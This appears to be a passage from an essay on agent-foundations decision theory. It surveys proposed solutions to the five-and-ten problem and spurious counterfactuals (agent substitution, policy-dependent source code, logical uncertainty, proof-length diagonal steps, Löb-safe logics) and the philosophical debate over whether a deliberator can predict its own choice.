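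A causal or functional model still works when the agent knows what it will do, but someone has to locate the agent first. Proof search doesn't need this step because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a proof of what follows from A() = a identifies the agent implicitly. But proof search fails if the agent proves too early what it will do.

### Replacing the agent or its code

An outside observer can easily solve the five-and-ten problem by running the world with a program that always takes the $5, then with one that always takes the $10, and comparing the results. An agent could evaluate substitutes for itself in the same way. T might then prove A() = 5 without harm, because the comparison doesn't use A's real output. This is consistent with a principle in *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* that an agent should not infer an option's utility from having chosen it.

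Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can put a different agent into the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for the agent, and that this division is most of the difficulty. If Newcomb's predictor runs A2, a program written differently from A, replacing only A leaves the prediction unchanged. Substitution also changes how the agent decides, so it can mislead when the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent.

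*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* recommends changing the agent's past self as well. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had always been going to choose differently, the predictor would have examined something different. This approach avoids the contradiction of supposing that a function returns b when it really returns a, but it also changes part of what one would normally count as the environment.

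Taylor develops a similar idea called policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Code A returns X in that situation, so a robot that took Y would have had some other code, B, and would not have seen that its code was A. On this account, what an agent observes about its code depends on its whole policy, including its later actions. This means giving up the ordinary assumption that observations depend only on earlier actions.

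Taylor argues that the diagonal step is then unnecessary. A spurious proof about Y uses the fact that A returns X. But an agent that supposes it takes Y also supposes that its code is not A, so the proof no longer applies.

Demski objected that the worlds where the agent has different code may differ from the real one in irrelevant ways. Suppose the agent has faced the same choice many times and has learned that going left always yields 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite that history. One such version might have a built-in exception that makes it go right whenever it has done so at most a tenth of the time. If the worlds containing these versions vary widely in value, some will look much better than the real one. The agent may then imitate the versions of itself in those worlds, and so never learn to go left more than about 90% of the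 time.

Taylor answered that if an agent built to maximise some quantity goes right when left is obviously better, it is more reasonable to conclude that the agent isn't really maximising that quantity than that maximising it led the agent right. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected his problem to arise. The proposal does not specify which other code the agent would have had, and Taylor concedes that the troll at the bridge could punish some ways of filling this in, such as adding a special case to the program. She prefers the proposal because it at least does not commit her to contradictory worlds.

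### Uncertainty about one's own computation

An agent with limited computing power does not know every logical truth. Before it finishes deliberating, it may be uncertain what its own code returns, just as it may be uncertain about a distant digit of π. A theory of logical uncertainty would give each action a positive probability during that time, without a rule for hiding anything. The agent could also treat a predictor's program as evidence about its own output. Nobody would then have to mark the copies in advance, provided that the agent can learn which computations are correlated with its own.

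Soares and Fallenstein hoped in 2015 that a theory of logical uncertainty would clarify counterpossibles, but thought that no satisfactory one existed yet. Logical induction is a later such theory, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays uncertain about its action for long enough. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent without logical omniscience may still discover its action before acting, and then it divides by zero again.

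In reply to Taylor, Demski proposed treating conditional probability as a basic quantity instead of defining it as a ratio, so that the probability of u given a can have a value even when a has probability 0. Demski credits Alan Hájek with the general idea and claims that an agent using it could avoid the errors of both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. The agent could then be certain of its action and still have sensible expectations about the actions it won't take. But the ratio no longer constrains those expectations, so something else has to make them accurate.

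### Proof length and the premises of Löb's theorem

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) describes its proof-theoretic solution as one in which choosing the bad option is logically impossible but the agent can reason about it anyway. The agent f considers each action s in turn and searches PA's proofs in order of length until it finds a proof of f = s → u = r for some number r. If it first finds a proof of f ≠ s, it immediately returns s. Otherwise it compares the values it has found. After Nesov commented on the post, its author acknowledged that this is the diagonal step under a different name.

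This version is convenient in that f searches for as long as each action needs, whereas Nesov's finite diagonal step requires the designer to choose a search length in advance. If the shortest proof of an implication for s has length n, then PA has no proof of f ≠ s of length n or less, since f would find it and make PA inconsistent. Any spurious implication that f accepts must therefore have a shorter proof than one that goes through a proof of f ≠ s.

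Like the shorter version of Nesov's check, this does not exclude every spurious implication, because f may accept one before it reaches the longer proof that refutes s. The author suggests searching a little further, for example to n + 100, but that is enough only if the proper implication has a short proof.

Like Nesov's agent without an oracle, f needs to be ignorant of its action only until it has compared the alternatives. The post also includes a joking version for humans, in which anyone who concludes they would definitely never do something must do it immediately. Since someone might think "I would never scream in public," the post advises choosing a list of acceptable options first.

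Another approach is to remove one of the premises of Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) drops positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. It instead requires the weaker condition that an agent that believes φ considers it possible that it knows φ. Löb's theorem for belief then fails in a simple two-world model.

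An agent cannot apply this remedy to its proofs in PA, because PA proves □φ → □□φ. It would have to act on beliefs that follow a different logic, and Ahrenbach's logic describes only knowledge and belief. It has no rule for choosing and no account of where the agent is in its world. An agent can also become certain of its action without Löb's theorem, by running its own code and seeing the result, and it then has the same vacuous implications. Giving up the theorem may also prevent two FairBots from cooperating, since they cooperate because of it. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the new logic would cooperate.

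The new logic's treatment of knowledge is also inconsistent with self-reference. The logic keeps the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Ahrenbach wants such agents to be able to reason about self-referential sentences, so let k be equivalent to "the agent does not know k". If the agent knew k, then k would be true, and so the agent would not know k. The agent therefore does not know k, which makes k true. This proves k as a theorem, so the agent knows k, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use positive introspection. It does not apply to belief, because an agent can believe something false.

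### Can a deliberator predict its own choice?

Philosophers have a parallel debate about people. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that someone who is deliberating cannot assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. They argue that if a probability is a willingness to bet at certain odds, offering someone a bet on their own action doesn't measure anything, because winning the bet becomes a reason to take the action. They also argue that such probabilities would not help in making the choice. James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Hájek disagree and think that a person can predict their own choice while deliberating.

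Gallow's examples bear on whether the probabilities have a use. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. His predictions are extremely reliable, and for simplicity Gallow treats them as perfect. If surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, causal decision theory gives

U(Aleppo) = C(Damascus) and U(Damascus) = C(Aleppo),

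where C is your credence about where you will go. If you are more than 50% confident that you will go to Aleppo, the theory tells you to go to Damascus, and the reverse. You can predict your choice and still evaluate both options, but the theory then forbids what you predict.

The opposite happens if a fairy godmother leaves a cake in the city she predicts. Each city's utility now equals your credence that you will go there, so expecting to go to either city gives you reason to go there. If the Damascus cake were twice as good, someone certain of going to Aleppo would still have reason to go there, and would get the worse cake. The result resembles the five-and-ten problem, but the reasoning is not spurious in the same way, because there really is no cake in Damascus if she has predicted Aleppo.

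Gallow considers it a problem that the theory's advice depends on self-prediction, but he says the problem also arises without foreknowledge. By foreknowledge he means knowledge of the future that is caused by future events themselves. Such knowledge can even improve a choice. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and a reliable oracle has seen that the coin will land tails. If would_a uses the coin's 50% chance, the bet is worth $25 whatever the oracle reports. Gallow instead requires would_a to hold fixed everything causally independent of the choice, including how the coin lands, so the bet is worth −$50 and the agent declines it.

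Levi and Spohn's claim concerns what a deliberator can coherently believe, and the dispute about it is partly psychological and partly normative. The provability result is a mathematical fact about agents that act on proofs in a particular theory. The diagonal step keeps such an agent from proving its action before it chooses, but doesn't limit its confidence. If the agent also had probabilities, the fact that it has always taken the $10 before could make it 99% sure that it will do so again. Conversely, if Levi and Spohn are right, a human deliberator assigns no probabilities to the available options, even if some theory of arithmetic could prove which one they will take.
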